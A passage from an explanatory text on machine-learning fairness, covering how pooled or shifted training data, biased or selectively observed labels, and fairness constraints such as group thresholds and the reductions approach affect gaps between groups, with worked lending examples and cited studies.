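At hospital 199, the same additions that raised the overall AUC made results for the worst-served group much worse. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients, 48 of "other" race and 3 Asian patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients and perhaps no Asian patients. Getting 3 and then 2 predictions right out of 4 would give the accuracies of 0.750 and 0.500, and getting 7 and then 10 right out of 12 would give 0.583 and 0.833. The table is therefore poor evidence that similar sources help or harm minorities. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, a follow-up with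 the same hospitals, computed the score within racial groups and found no significant link between it and changes in a group's accuracy.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) selected both hospitals as examples of places whose patients differ systematically from the general population, so similar additions might have different effects at a more typical hospital.

### Shortcuts that pooling creates

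Combining sources can also create a pattern that exists in none of them alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection, MIMIC, and in 1.3% of those in another, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the combined data, an image from MIMIC is therefore about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH. A model can use this *spurious correlation* by recognizing where an image came from and raising or lowering its pneumonia score accordingly. That makes the model more likely to miss pneumonia in NIH patients and to raise false alarms about healthy MIMIC patients.

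An image's source is easy to identify. A neural network that saw only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image identified which of four collections it came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Compton and colleagues found that models trained only to detect disease also contained enough information to identify the source almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from the training data.

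To see whether the shortcut did harm, they trained models for nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, on one collection and then on two. They tested both versions on images from the same two collections, dividing the test images into four groups by collection and by presence of the disease. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), accuracy for the worst-performing group was lower after training on two collections, even though the added images came from one of the places where the model would be tested. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients the shortcut classified correctly and fell for the others. When they kept the total number of images fixed, training on two collections was worse in 51% of comparisons.

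For most diseases, the results were worse when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original one. How hard the disease is to detect may also matter. Adding a second source nearly always helped with enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect, but often hurt with pneumonia, where a model may gain more from the shortcut. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for enlarged hearts and 0.16 for pneumonia, which means many of these models were unfit for use anyway.

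One remedy is to remove healthy images from the collection where the disease is rarer until both have the same share of sick patients. In the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, balancing the data this way beat ordinary pooling 45 times but beat training on one source only 33 times. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discards so much data. Matching MIMIC's share of pneumonia, for instance, would mean removing about four fifths of the NIH images.

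The groups in this study were combinations of hospital and disease, but the same shortcut could produce a racial gap if the hospitals served different populations. If one hospital treated mostly Black patients and had less recorded pneumonia, the model would miss a larger share of pneumonia cases among Black patients than among other patients.

### When one group's data harm another

Adding data from one group can make a model less accurate for another, even when the model learns no shortcut. The allocation formula in an earlier section relies on the assumption that additional records never make results worse. Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, dropped that assumption and described two ways in which records from group B can increase the error for group A.

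The model may be too simple to fit both groups. In the earlier example, group B repays slightly more often than group A at every income. A model that can't use group membership has to fit one line to everyone, so each additional record from group B moves the line further from group A. Letting the model use a different starting level for each group fixes this.

The second possibility arises when group B's records are noisier, even if one line fits both groups. A small or moderate number of these records adds more noise than information, but a very large number helps group A. Training a separate model for each group would lose that benefit, so Rolf and colleagues suggest giving the noisier records less weight.

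They looked for such effects in reviews of history and fantasy books, using a model that predicted which reviews gave five stars. Adding reviews of one genre lowered the AUC for the other only when the training data already included plenty of reviews of that other genre, as with the 1,000 town loans in the lender's table. The losses were small, and sometimes a moderate number of reviews from the other genre gave the best result. A second experiment classified online comments about women, men, Christians and Muslims as toxic or not. Larger language models performed better overall, but in some cases data about other groups reduced their performance more.

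Matching the training data to each group can also widen the gap in false positive rates between groups. *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Goel and Ash, 2022) analysed about 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin courts between 2000 and 2018, using models that predicted whether a convicted person would commit another offence within two years. With a single XGBoost model for everyone, the false positive rate was 24.5% for Black defendants and 21.6% for white defendants. With a separate model for each group, the rates were 29.5% and 19.8%, so the gap more than tripled. Accuracy for Black defendants rose only from 64.6% to 65.2%. Recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants (46% against 40%), which probably led the model trained only on their data to assign higher risks.

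### Changes over time

The cases a system handles also change over time. Li and colleagues trained models on 14 overlapping two-year periods and tested each on later cases. For example, a model trained on cases from 2000 and 2001 made predictions for 2003 and 2004. The AUC was stable across the periods, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell from about 8 percentage points in the earliest period to less than 2 in the latest.

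The later cases might have been easier to treat equally, so the researchers also tested all 14 models on one fixed set of cases from every year. Models trained on older data still had larger gaps. Part of the reason may be that the database is less complete for earlier years, so someone sentenced in 2000 appears to have fewer previous offences than a similar person sentenced in 2018. The average recorded number differed about fourfold between those years. Reoffending rates also fell, as did the differences in those rates between groups.

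The period made more difference than the amount of data. When Li and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 cases, nothing changed for logistic regression, and the changes for XGBoost were usually below one percentage point. Adjusting each group's share of the training data did not reliably help either. The largest gaps in error rates appeared when the training set had equal numbers of Black and white defendants both among those who reoffended and among those who did not. The researchers found this surprising and left the explanation to future work. The gaps were much the same whether they tested the models on similarly balanced cases or on the original mix.

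Adding nine facts about each defendant's neighbourhood, such as its median income, narrowed every gap measured, while adding race widened the gaps. According to the paper, an earlier study of the COMPAS data found that adding neighbourhood facts had the opposite effect.

Discarding old records does not always help, because it leaves fewer to learn from. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested models that predict suicide risk from health records. A model trained only on the current period had an AUC of 0.763, and leaving out the older data hurt its performance. But some models lost more than 17% of their AUC when their training data were eight years older than the test cases. The paper's proposed method, which combines older and newer data, had an average AUC of 0.881 across different training periods and stayed above 0.86 even with data from a decade earlier. These results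 are for all patients together, so they do not show whether the method also keeps gaps between groups stable.

### Using a small local sample

Shen and colleagues' similarity score is meant to predict whether data from a source will help. A developer who has a few outcomes from the place of use can test this directly. *When to Transfer* (2025) proposes adding data from several sources in chunks, chosen using a small local validation set.

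Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, combine models instead of records:

1. Train several models on each site's data and several more on all the data together.
2. Use each model to predict outcomes for a small sample of people at the new site.
3. Find the weighted average of the models that best fits those people's true outcomes.

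In a simulation with two sites like the new one and two unlike it, this method gave more weight to the similar sites as the differences grew. With a moderate difference and 25 people from the new site, its error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for models trained on those people alone. With 150 people, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008. Adding the local records to the pooled data was much less effective, because the other sites' records far outnumbered them. But with no local sample, the method did worse than pooling when the sites differed greatly, with an error of 0.103 compared with 0.080.

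Bayly and colleagues then used records of 1,850 patients at ten American centres to predict when people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. Compared with pooling, the method reduced the error at six centres, made little difference at three and increased it at one. With 100 local patients, for example, it reduced the error at one centre from 0.141 to 0.124. The researchers suggest that the method works best when another centre is similar, but it brought little benefit at a centre with a very close match and helped at one with no close match. They did not report results by race or sex, so the study does not show which groups benefited.

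Borrowing from other sites becomes less useful as local data accumulate. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), a model trained at two other institutions generally beat a local model when local records were scarce, but local models usually caught up after several thousand examples. A small group of patients at the new site may take years to supply that many examples.

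Local outcomes can also be slow to arrive. A lender has to wait for loans to fall due, and a dementia clinic may wait years for a diagnosis. In the meantime, a developer can check which cases are unlike the training data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scored patients by their similarity to those used to develop a model and found that errors rose as similarity fell. The model seemed to perform worse at four outside hospitals, but at three of them the difference shrank or disappeared when the researchers looked only at patients who resembled those in the training data. The paper suggests withholding predictions for patients who are very different from the training data. If those patients belong mostly to one group, that group would get fewer wrong predictions but also lose whatever benefit the model provides.

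## Errors and bias in the recorded outcomes

Training data can come from the right people, place and time and still record outcomes incorrectly. *Label noise* is any mismatch between recorded and true outcomes. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses *label bias* only for systematic errors linked to a particular group, annotator, tool or procedure.

Suppose the invented lender's software misses some cash payments, which are more common in group B, and so records a fifth of group B's repaid loans as defaults. Among people in group B with a true repayment chance of 0.6, the files show only 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, repaying. The model therefore scores them 0.48, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 turns them away.

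More records make this mistake more certain. With 100 records of such people, random variation would push the estimate above 0.5 about a third of the time, but with 10,000 it almost never would. The lender wrongly declines everyone in group B whose true chance of repaying lies between t and t/(1 − f), where t is the threshold and f is the share of positives recorded as negative. Here that range is 0.5 to 0.625. Checking calibration against the same records would not reveal the problem, because a score of 0.48 matches the recorded repayment rate.

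*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, which found that leaving a group out of the training data often mattered little, also tested the effect of wrong labels. The researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data but not in the test data. The table shows the gap in equal opportunity, in percentage points, for four of their eight comparisons.

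| Data and groups | Original labels | A fifth changed | All changed | Group left out instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| COMPAS, white and African American | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Census employment, white and other | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

In the Adult data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap in true positive rates as much as removing all women from the training data. The effect was smaller in the last two datasets, where the other recorded features reveal less about a person's group. A model that can't tell the groups apart spreads the false negatives across both, so the true positive rate falls in each group even though the gap between them stays small.

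Wrong labels can also cancel the benefit of collecting more data from a group. Including women in the Adult training data narrowed the gap by 13 points with the original labels, but made almost no difference when a fifth of the high-earning women were mislabelled. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels changed, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of the training data, although most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

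The fix depends on why the labels are wrong. Developers may have recorded an outcome that was easy to measure instead of the one that matters, they may know outcomes only for people who were selected earlier, or they may rely on annotators who make more mistakes about one group.

### Health costs as a substitute for health needs

The best-known example of a substitute, or *proxy*, comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

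The model did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

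Hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination. More accurate predictions of cost would reproduce this difference more closely.

To estimate its effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict.

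They then trained three models of their own, using the same inputs but a different label for each. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

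Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients without adding patients, inputs or a fairness constraint. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score band at the same rates. Enrolling those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

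The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and researchers replaced the cost label with an index of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in predictions on existing data, not in who later received care. A count of chronic conditions may also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

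### Outcomes known only for people selected earlier

A real lender, unlike the invented one used so far, knows outcomes only for the people it approved. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. It also affects bail decisions, because only released defendants can fail to appear in court, and policing, because a search can find a weapon only on someone the police stop.

Selective labels can cause a fairness constraint to make decisions less fair. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 200 reliable applicants, 100 with high scores and 100 with low scores. Past loan officers lent to all of them in group A, but in group B they lent to everyone with a high score and only 25 people with low scores. The table shows the true positive rates of two new rules, measured first on past borrowers and then on all reliable applicants.

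| Rule | A, past borrowers | B, past borrowers | A, all applicants | B, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve high scorers only | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Also approve 60% of group A's low scorers | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The first rule approves the same share of reliable borrowers in both groups, but it looks unfair to group A because the files contain few of the reliable group B members it rejects. The second rule meets equal opportunity in the files, but in use it creates a 30-point gap against group B, which past loan officers treated more harshly.

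*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) calls the cause a *disparate benefit of the doubt*. It compares the scores of reliable people in the files with those of all reliable people in the same group. Suppose the scores in the files are generally no higher than those of all reliable people in one group, but generally higher in the other. Every rule that sets thresholds to equalize opportunity in the files then treats the second group no better than the first in practice, and at least one such rule treats it worse. This condition fails if lenders pick higher scorers from both groups, as sensible lenders tend to do. Even then, the conclusion can hold over a range of thresholds if past selection was sufficiently stricter for one group.

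Kallus and Zhou applied this to New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on the stops to predict whether a search for a weapon would find nothing, then adjusted it to satisfy equal opportunity. Among people the police had stopped, the adjusted model targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. Across the city's whole population, they estimated that the share of innocent people targeted would be 11% for white people, 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

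These estimates come from reweighting the stops to match the share of residents in each combination of race and precinct. This assumes that the people police stopped resemble others of the same race in the same precinct on everything else the model uses, which is a strong assumption because officers chose whom to stop.

A lender that keeps its declined applications can use the same remedy. It weights each past borrower by the inverse of the chance that an applicant with the same recorded facts got a loan. In the example, each of the 25 low-scoring reliable borrowers in group B would count four times, so they would represent all 100. This works only if past approvals depended on recorded facts and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, because the lender has no borrowers to reweight from a group it always declined.

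Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out what can in principle be learned from such files by diagramming which facts influence the decision, which influence the outcome and which the files omit. If software approved loans using only the recorded facts, the lender can still learn the chance of repayment for each kind of person who sometimes got a loan. But without outside data, the lender can't learn how common each kind is among all applicants, so it can't calculate their overall approval or error rates.

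Human decisions are harder to correct for. The presence of a defendant's family in court could affect both the judge's decision to release the defendant and the chance of reoffending. If the files don't mention the family, no number of records makes it possible to work out even the chance of reoffending given the recorded facts.

Goel and colleagues also imitated selective labels by deleting people with low predicted chances of a favourable outcome from the Adult and COMPAS training data. They trained models using a standard fairness method that reweights records, then tested the models on complete data. With the deletions, the gap in equal opportunity was 13.3 points in the Adult data and 22.7 in the COMPAS data, compared with 2.9 and 1.1 without them. To reduce the problem, they recommend keeping information about people who were turned down and recording more of what human decision-makers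 see.

### Transcripts that corrected the speakers

Annotation errors can also create a gap that does not exist. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, set out to audit speech recognition services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in India. They recorded conversations with 112 urban and rural students who spoke English as a second language and hired freelance transcribers to write down what the students had said. They then calculated each service's *word error rate*:

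word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the human transcript

With the original transcripts, the services appeared to work much worse for rural speakers than for urban ones. The research team then corrected the transcripts in two rounds, first undoing the transcribers' changes to the students' grammar and phrasing, then restoring fillers such as "umm" and words that speakers had broken off. After these corrections, the difference disappeared.

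The rural students had made more grammatical mistakes, and the transcribers, who lived in cities, had corrected them despite instructions not to. If a student says "he go to the school yesterday" and the transcriber writes "he went to school yesterday", a service that reproduces the student's words exactly is scored as making one substitution and one insertion against a five-word transcript, an error rate of 40%.

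The sample was small, and the researchers corrected the transcripts themselves. Their result shows that an auditor who hires more transcribers of the same kind could measure a false gap very precisely, but it does not mean that other gaps in speech recognition are false.

### Testing hiring models with invented applicants

A model trained on employers' past decisions learns from labels that reflect any prejudice the employers had. Ordinary hiring records don't show how much prejudice there was, because groups of applicants may also differ in qualifications. An *audit study* avoids this problem by sending employers invented applicants who are comparable except for a characteristic such as age. If employers respond to one group more often, the difference measures discrimination.

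Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used an audit study that had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers invited 19% of applicants aged about 30 to interview, but 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The résumés were comparable, so without age discrimination the rates should have been equal.

The researchers trained a random forest and a neural network to predict which applicants would get an interview, and each model selected the 16% with the highest scores. They measured fairness by the gap in false positive rates, the rate among younger applicants minus the rate among older ones. A positive gap means the model selects a larger share of younger applicants than older ones among those labeled as people who should not get an interview.

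Wrong labels can hide such a gap. In an example from the paper, a model selects 30 of 100 younger applicants whom employers rejected and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose employers also interviewed 20 younger applicants they should have rejected, and 20 of the older applicants they rejected should have had an interview. If the model selected 15 from each group of 20, it selected 45 of the 120 younger applicants who should have been rejected and 5 of the 80 older ones. The gap is then about 31 points, although the model's decisions have not changed.

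Sariola and colleagues compared two ways of preparing the data. The first was a common method that *equalizes base rates* by deleting rejected older applicants at random until both groups have the same interview rate. It does not change the label of any older applicant whom an employer unfairly rejected. The second repairs labels:

1. Train a model to predict the chance of an interview from the résumé and age group.
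2. For each applicant, compare the predictions for a younger and an older person with the same résumé.
3. Use this difference to choose pairs of labels to change, removing an interview from a younger applicant and giving one to an older applicant.
4. Stop when the interview rates are equal.

The table shows the gaps for the random forest, in percentage points.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap |
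|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 3.8 |
| Equalized base rates | Original | −3.1 |
| Equalized base rates | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 1.7 |

Equalizing base rates seemed to favour older applicants slightly when measured against employers' original decisions, but it still favoured younger ones when measured against the repaired labels. The neural network's gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%. Also repairing the training labels reduced the random forest's gap by 60% and lowered its AUC by about one point.

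The problem grew when the researchers resampled the data to double the discrimination. With equalized base rates, the random forest's gap was −3.8 points on the original labels and 13.3 on the repaired ones. The problem grew again when they made Spanish speakers, whom employers favoured, much more common among younger applicants, as might happen in ordinary hiring records. In the most extreme case, the neural network's gap was −11 points on the original labels and 27 on the repaired ones.

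The repaired labels are estimates, because an audit study shows how many decisions age affected but not which ones. The test in the last row of the table also favours the repair, because the same procedure repaired both the training and test labels. As printed, the procedure gives interviews to the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least, although by the argument for the repair they should go to those for whom it mattered most. The models also predicted interviews poorly, with AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.59, when guessing would give 0.5. The evidence that original labels can hide a gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for this repair.

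### Scoring applications against a rubric

Another approach keeps the biased labels but limits what the model can learn from them. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Developers often convert such documents into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Isley and colleagues instead worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 items on topics such as coursework, grades and work experience. Language models then scored each application on every item.

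They measured bias as an audit study would, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application and recording how much higher the model scored the male version than the female one. If the errors in the labels depend only on gender, then for a model that predicts those labels as well as its inputs allow,

bias = bias with correct labels + (average error in men's labels − average error in women's labels) × change in apparent gender

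The last factor is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man rises when the application changes from the female to the male version. If the model's inputs give no sign of gender, this factor is zero, and the model can't apply the label errors differently to men and women. If the inputs reveal gender completely, the model reproduces the whole difference.

With ordinary embeddings, the factor was 0.91 and the bias with correct labels was −0.64 points, slightly in women's favour. If labels were on average one point too high for men and one point too low for women, the model would favour men by about 1.2 points (2 × 0.91 − 0.64). Most applicants' scores lay between 10 and 17 points.

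For the test, Isley and colleagues treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then added points to men's scores and subtracted them from women's. They trained models on these altered scores and admitted the top 20% of applicants. When the advantage was largest, averaging 2.5 points each way, the model using ordinary embeddings selected almost no women. The model using rubric scores showed almost no bias at any level of advantage. It also selected the classes with the highest average original score and the best gender balance.

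Simpler remedies did not work as well. A model could still predict gender from embeddings computed without names, pronouns and similar signs, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.62 from the rubric scores. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the measured bias but admitted fewer women. With correct labels, the embedding model's slight preference for women seemed to make up for qualifications it missed, and averaging removed that preference.

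A model that used both embeddings and rubric scores predicted the altered labels better than a model that used the rubric alone, but it predicted the original scores worse. This limits the earlier conclusion that new facts about people improve decisions, because extra facts can help a model reproduce bias when the labels are biased.

The test conditions favoured the rubric. The researchers developed it with the admissions staff whose scores served as the truth, so it covered most of what those scores rewarded. The added bias also depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. When Isley and colleagues added points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which the rubric records, the quality of the admitted class fell as the advantage grew. The results also come from one programme. A rubric takes considerable time and expertise to build, and it leaves out group membership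 even where that is medically relevant.

### What correct labels cost

Better labels are much harder to get in some cases than in others. Obermeyer and colleagues found theirs in existing medical records and kept the rest of the training process, though choosing them took medical knowledge and experiment. The Indian speech audit needed two further reviews of its transcripts. A lender with selective labels has to accept bad loans to get better labels. If the invented lender approved 50 of group B's applicants who score 0.4 to learn whether they repay, it should expect 30 defaults.

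Correcting every label is often unnecessary. In the cash example, the files show that 48% of one kind of borrower repaid, but 60% actually did. If the lender checks the bank statements of 100 randomly chosen borrowers of this kind who are recorded as defaulters, it should find that about 23 of them repaid. The corrected estimate is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.23, or 0.60, with a typical error of about two percentage points. A hundred reliable checks can therefore reverse a decision that a million more unchecked records would not change. The lender has to check each kind of borrower separately unless it can assume that errors are equally common among them.

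*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes choosing which group's labels to check first by comparing how well a model separates recorded positives from negatives in each group. Mislabelled positives make the separation worse, but genuine noise does too, so poor separation is a reason to check the labels but doesn't prove they are wrong.

A trusted sample is also useful for testing. With verified outcomes for 100 reliable borrowers from each group, the lender could measure its original 30-point gap in true positive rates with a typical error of about 6 points. That is enough to detect the gap, but not to distinguish a 5-point gap from none. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes an automatic method for correcting labels, cites an estimate that 3.4% of the labels in ten widely used test sets are wrong. If such errors fall mostly on one group, they could account for many of the smaller gaps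 that researchers report. A fairness constraint can sometimes undo label bias, but *GFLC* also cites evidence that noisy labels can cause some fairness methods to produce more biased models than ordinary training does.

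## How fairness constraints work, and when they correct biased data

The remedies so far all change the records. A fairness constraint keeps the records unchanged and adds an assumption about the best model, for example that it approves the same share of reliable borrowers in every group. The constraint rules out models that fit faulty records but make bad decisions if the assumption is true, but it rules out the best model if the assumption is false.

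### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues, whose results for American credit scores appear earlier, keep the trained model and choose a separate threshold for each group:

1. For each group, work out the true and false positive rates that every possible threshold would give. Plotted against each other, these rates form the group's *ROC curve*.
2. Find the targets that satisfy the constraint. Equal opportunity needs a true positive rate that the groups share. Equalized odds needs a pair of rates that every group can reach.
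3. Choose the target at which mistakes cost least.
4. If no single threshold reaches the target in some group, switch at random between two thresholds.

Equal opportunity usually needs no randomness. Equalized odds often does, because the curves may not meet at a useful point.

Suppose the invented lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $120 on each default. It makes money on anyone with more than a 55% chance of repaying, so without a constraint it approves only people who score 0.9. The table shows the most profitable way to meet each rule.

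| Rule | A, repay | A, default | B, repay | B, default | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 8 | 36 | 4 | $9,360 |
| Equal opportunity | 72 | 8 | 54 | 31 | $7,920 |
| Equalized odds | 55 | 6 | 42 | 12 | $7,480 |

Under equal opportunity, the lender approves 45 of group B's 60 low scorers, chosen at random. This gives loans to 18 additional reliable borrowers, but also to 27 people who will default. Nobody in group A loses a loan, and the lender gives up $1,440.

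Under equalized odds, both groups have a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%. The lender achieves this by refusing 3 in 13 of group A's high scorers and approving 3 in 13 of group B's low scorers. About 17 reliable borrowers in group A lose their loans, and about 6 in group B gain one.

Who loses from equal opportunity depends on the cost of a default. If a default cost more than about $142, the cheapest way to equalize the true positive rates would be to lower group A's rate, as in the earlier example, and approve no additional applicants from group B.

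Hardt and colleagues argue that their constraints shift the burden of poor predictions from the people in a badly predicted group to the company, which can invest in better predictions. The example supports this argument when each default costs $120. Without a constraint, learning who pays their rent on time would raise the lender's profit by $1,120. Under equal opportunity, it would raise profit by about $2,330, because the lender could find most of group B's reliable borrowers without approving so many defaulters. When defaults cost more, however, part of the burden falls on borrowers in group A, who can't improve the predictions.

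If the scores are the best possible predictions, adjusting thresholds in this way gives the best decisions any model could make under the same constraint. Poor scores will still lead to poor decisions after the adjustment, so Hardt and colleagues recommend it only when a developer can no longer invest in better features and more data.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) presents a method that handles several fairness constraints at once. It first chooses the best pair of error rates for each group from that group's ROC curve, then randomizes between thresholds to reach those rates while changing as few decisions as possible. The method allows a small gap in each fairness measure because perfect equality on all of them is generally impossible. On the COMPAS records and the newer census income data, it approximately satisfied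 demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value together while changing few decisions.

### Training as a game

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group, which it may not. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the constraint into training, so that only the training records need group labels. They set up training as a game between two parts of the software. A learner chooses a model, and a second player sets penalties for breaking each limit. The learner tries to minimize

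error + the sum, over all limits, of penalty × (amount by which the model exceeds the limit)

and the second player tries to maximize it. The game runs as follows:

1. Start with the same penalty on every limit.
2. Train the model that has the lowest total cost at the current penalties.
3. Add up how far the models so far have exceeded each limit. Increase the penalties on limits with high totals and reduce the others, keeping the sum of all penalties below a cap.
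4. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small amount by departing from its average choice so far.
5. Keep all the models. For each new applicant, pick one at random and use its decision.

Any learning algorithm that accepts a different penalty for each record can do the training in the second step, because penalizing the model for approving too few people in group B works like lowering the penalty for every approval in that group.

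For example, suppose the invented lender wants demographic parity and counts every mistake equally. At first the learner approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The second player responds by adding a growing penalty for approvals in group A and an equal reward for approvals in group B. Approving one of group B's low scorers, who score 0.4, causes an average of 0.6 mistakes, while declining that person causes 0.4. Once the reward passes 0.2, the learner therefore switches to approving all of group B. That approval rate is too high, so the second player reduces the reward until it falls below 0.2 and the learner switches back. Over many rounds, about two thirds of the models approve group B's low scorers, so choosing one of the models at random for each applicant approves 80% of both groups.

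So two people in group B with identical files may get different decisions. A developer who finds this unacceptable can train models at a range of fixed penalties and choose one, though it will usually be somewhat less accurate or less fair. The method also works for equal opportunity and equalized odds. It can't enforce calibration or equal predictive value, because those rules compare people who received the same score or decision from the model, and the comparison groups would change with every new model.

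Agarwal and colleagues proved that the result has nearly the lowest error possible under the constraint. However, the gap among new applicants can exceed the limit, especially when a group has few records. For most kinds of model, the possible excess halves when a group's records quadruple. For equal opportunity, the only records that count are the group's positives. If there are few of them, a model that satisfies the constraint perfectly on the training records may still have a sizeable gap in use. A constraint therefore doesn't remove the need for records from small groups.

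### Recovering the right rule from biased records

Both methods measure the gap on the training records, which may be biased. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, found conditions under which a constraint still leads to the right model. They assume that a true rule, the best prediction anyone could make from the facts on file, approves the same share of both groups. They also assume that each person's outcome contradicts the rule with the same probability, called the noise, whatever their group or other characteristics. Both groups therefore have the same base rate, unlike the groups in the invented lender's files.

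Some people in group B are then left out of the data at random, with one probability for positives and another for negatives. Some of the remaining positives, also chosen at random, are wrongly labeled negative.

Suppose a different lender has made loans to 3,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The true rule would approve half of each group, and the noise is 20%. The lender's files are missing half of group B's repaid loans and wrongly list half of the remaining repaid loans as defaults.

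| | Rule approves, repaid | Rule approves, defaulted | Rule declines, repaid | Rule declines, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,200 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Group B, in truth | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B, in the files | 100 | 200 | 25 | 425 |

The files now show twice as many defaults as repayments among the people in group B whom the rule would approve. A model trained to make as few mistakes as possible on these files would decline everyone in group B. The next table lists the number of mistakes each model makes on the files.

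| Model | Mistakes, A | Mistakes, B | Total | True positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule for A, decline all of B | 600 | 125 | 725 | 80%, 0% |
| True rule for both | 600 | 225 | 825 | 80%, 80% |
| Decline everyone | 1,500 | 125 | 1,625 | 0%, 0% |
| Approve everyone | 1,500 | 625 | 2,125 | 100%, 100% |

Equal opportunity rules out the first model. To decline everyone in group B, the lender would also have to decline everyone in group A, which adds 900 mistakes. The true rule has the fewest mistakes among the models that remain, so training under the constraint produces it. The lender doesn't need to know how many records are missing or wrong.

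This works because the true rule still satisfies equal opportunity in the biased files. In group B, it approves 400 of the 500 borrowers who are actually reliable and 100 of the 125 recorded as reliable in the files. Both approval rates are 80%, because the missing and mislabelled people are a random sample of the reliable borrowers.

Blum and Stangl proved that, of all the models that satisfy equal opportunity, the one with the fewest mistakes on the files is always the true rule, declining everyone or approving everyone. Two conditions ensure that it is the true rule. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the noise, β₊ and β₋ the shares of group B's positives and negatives that stay in the files, and ν the share of the remaining positives that get the wrong label. Then

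(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

ensures that the true rule beats declining everyone, and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

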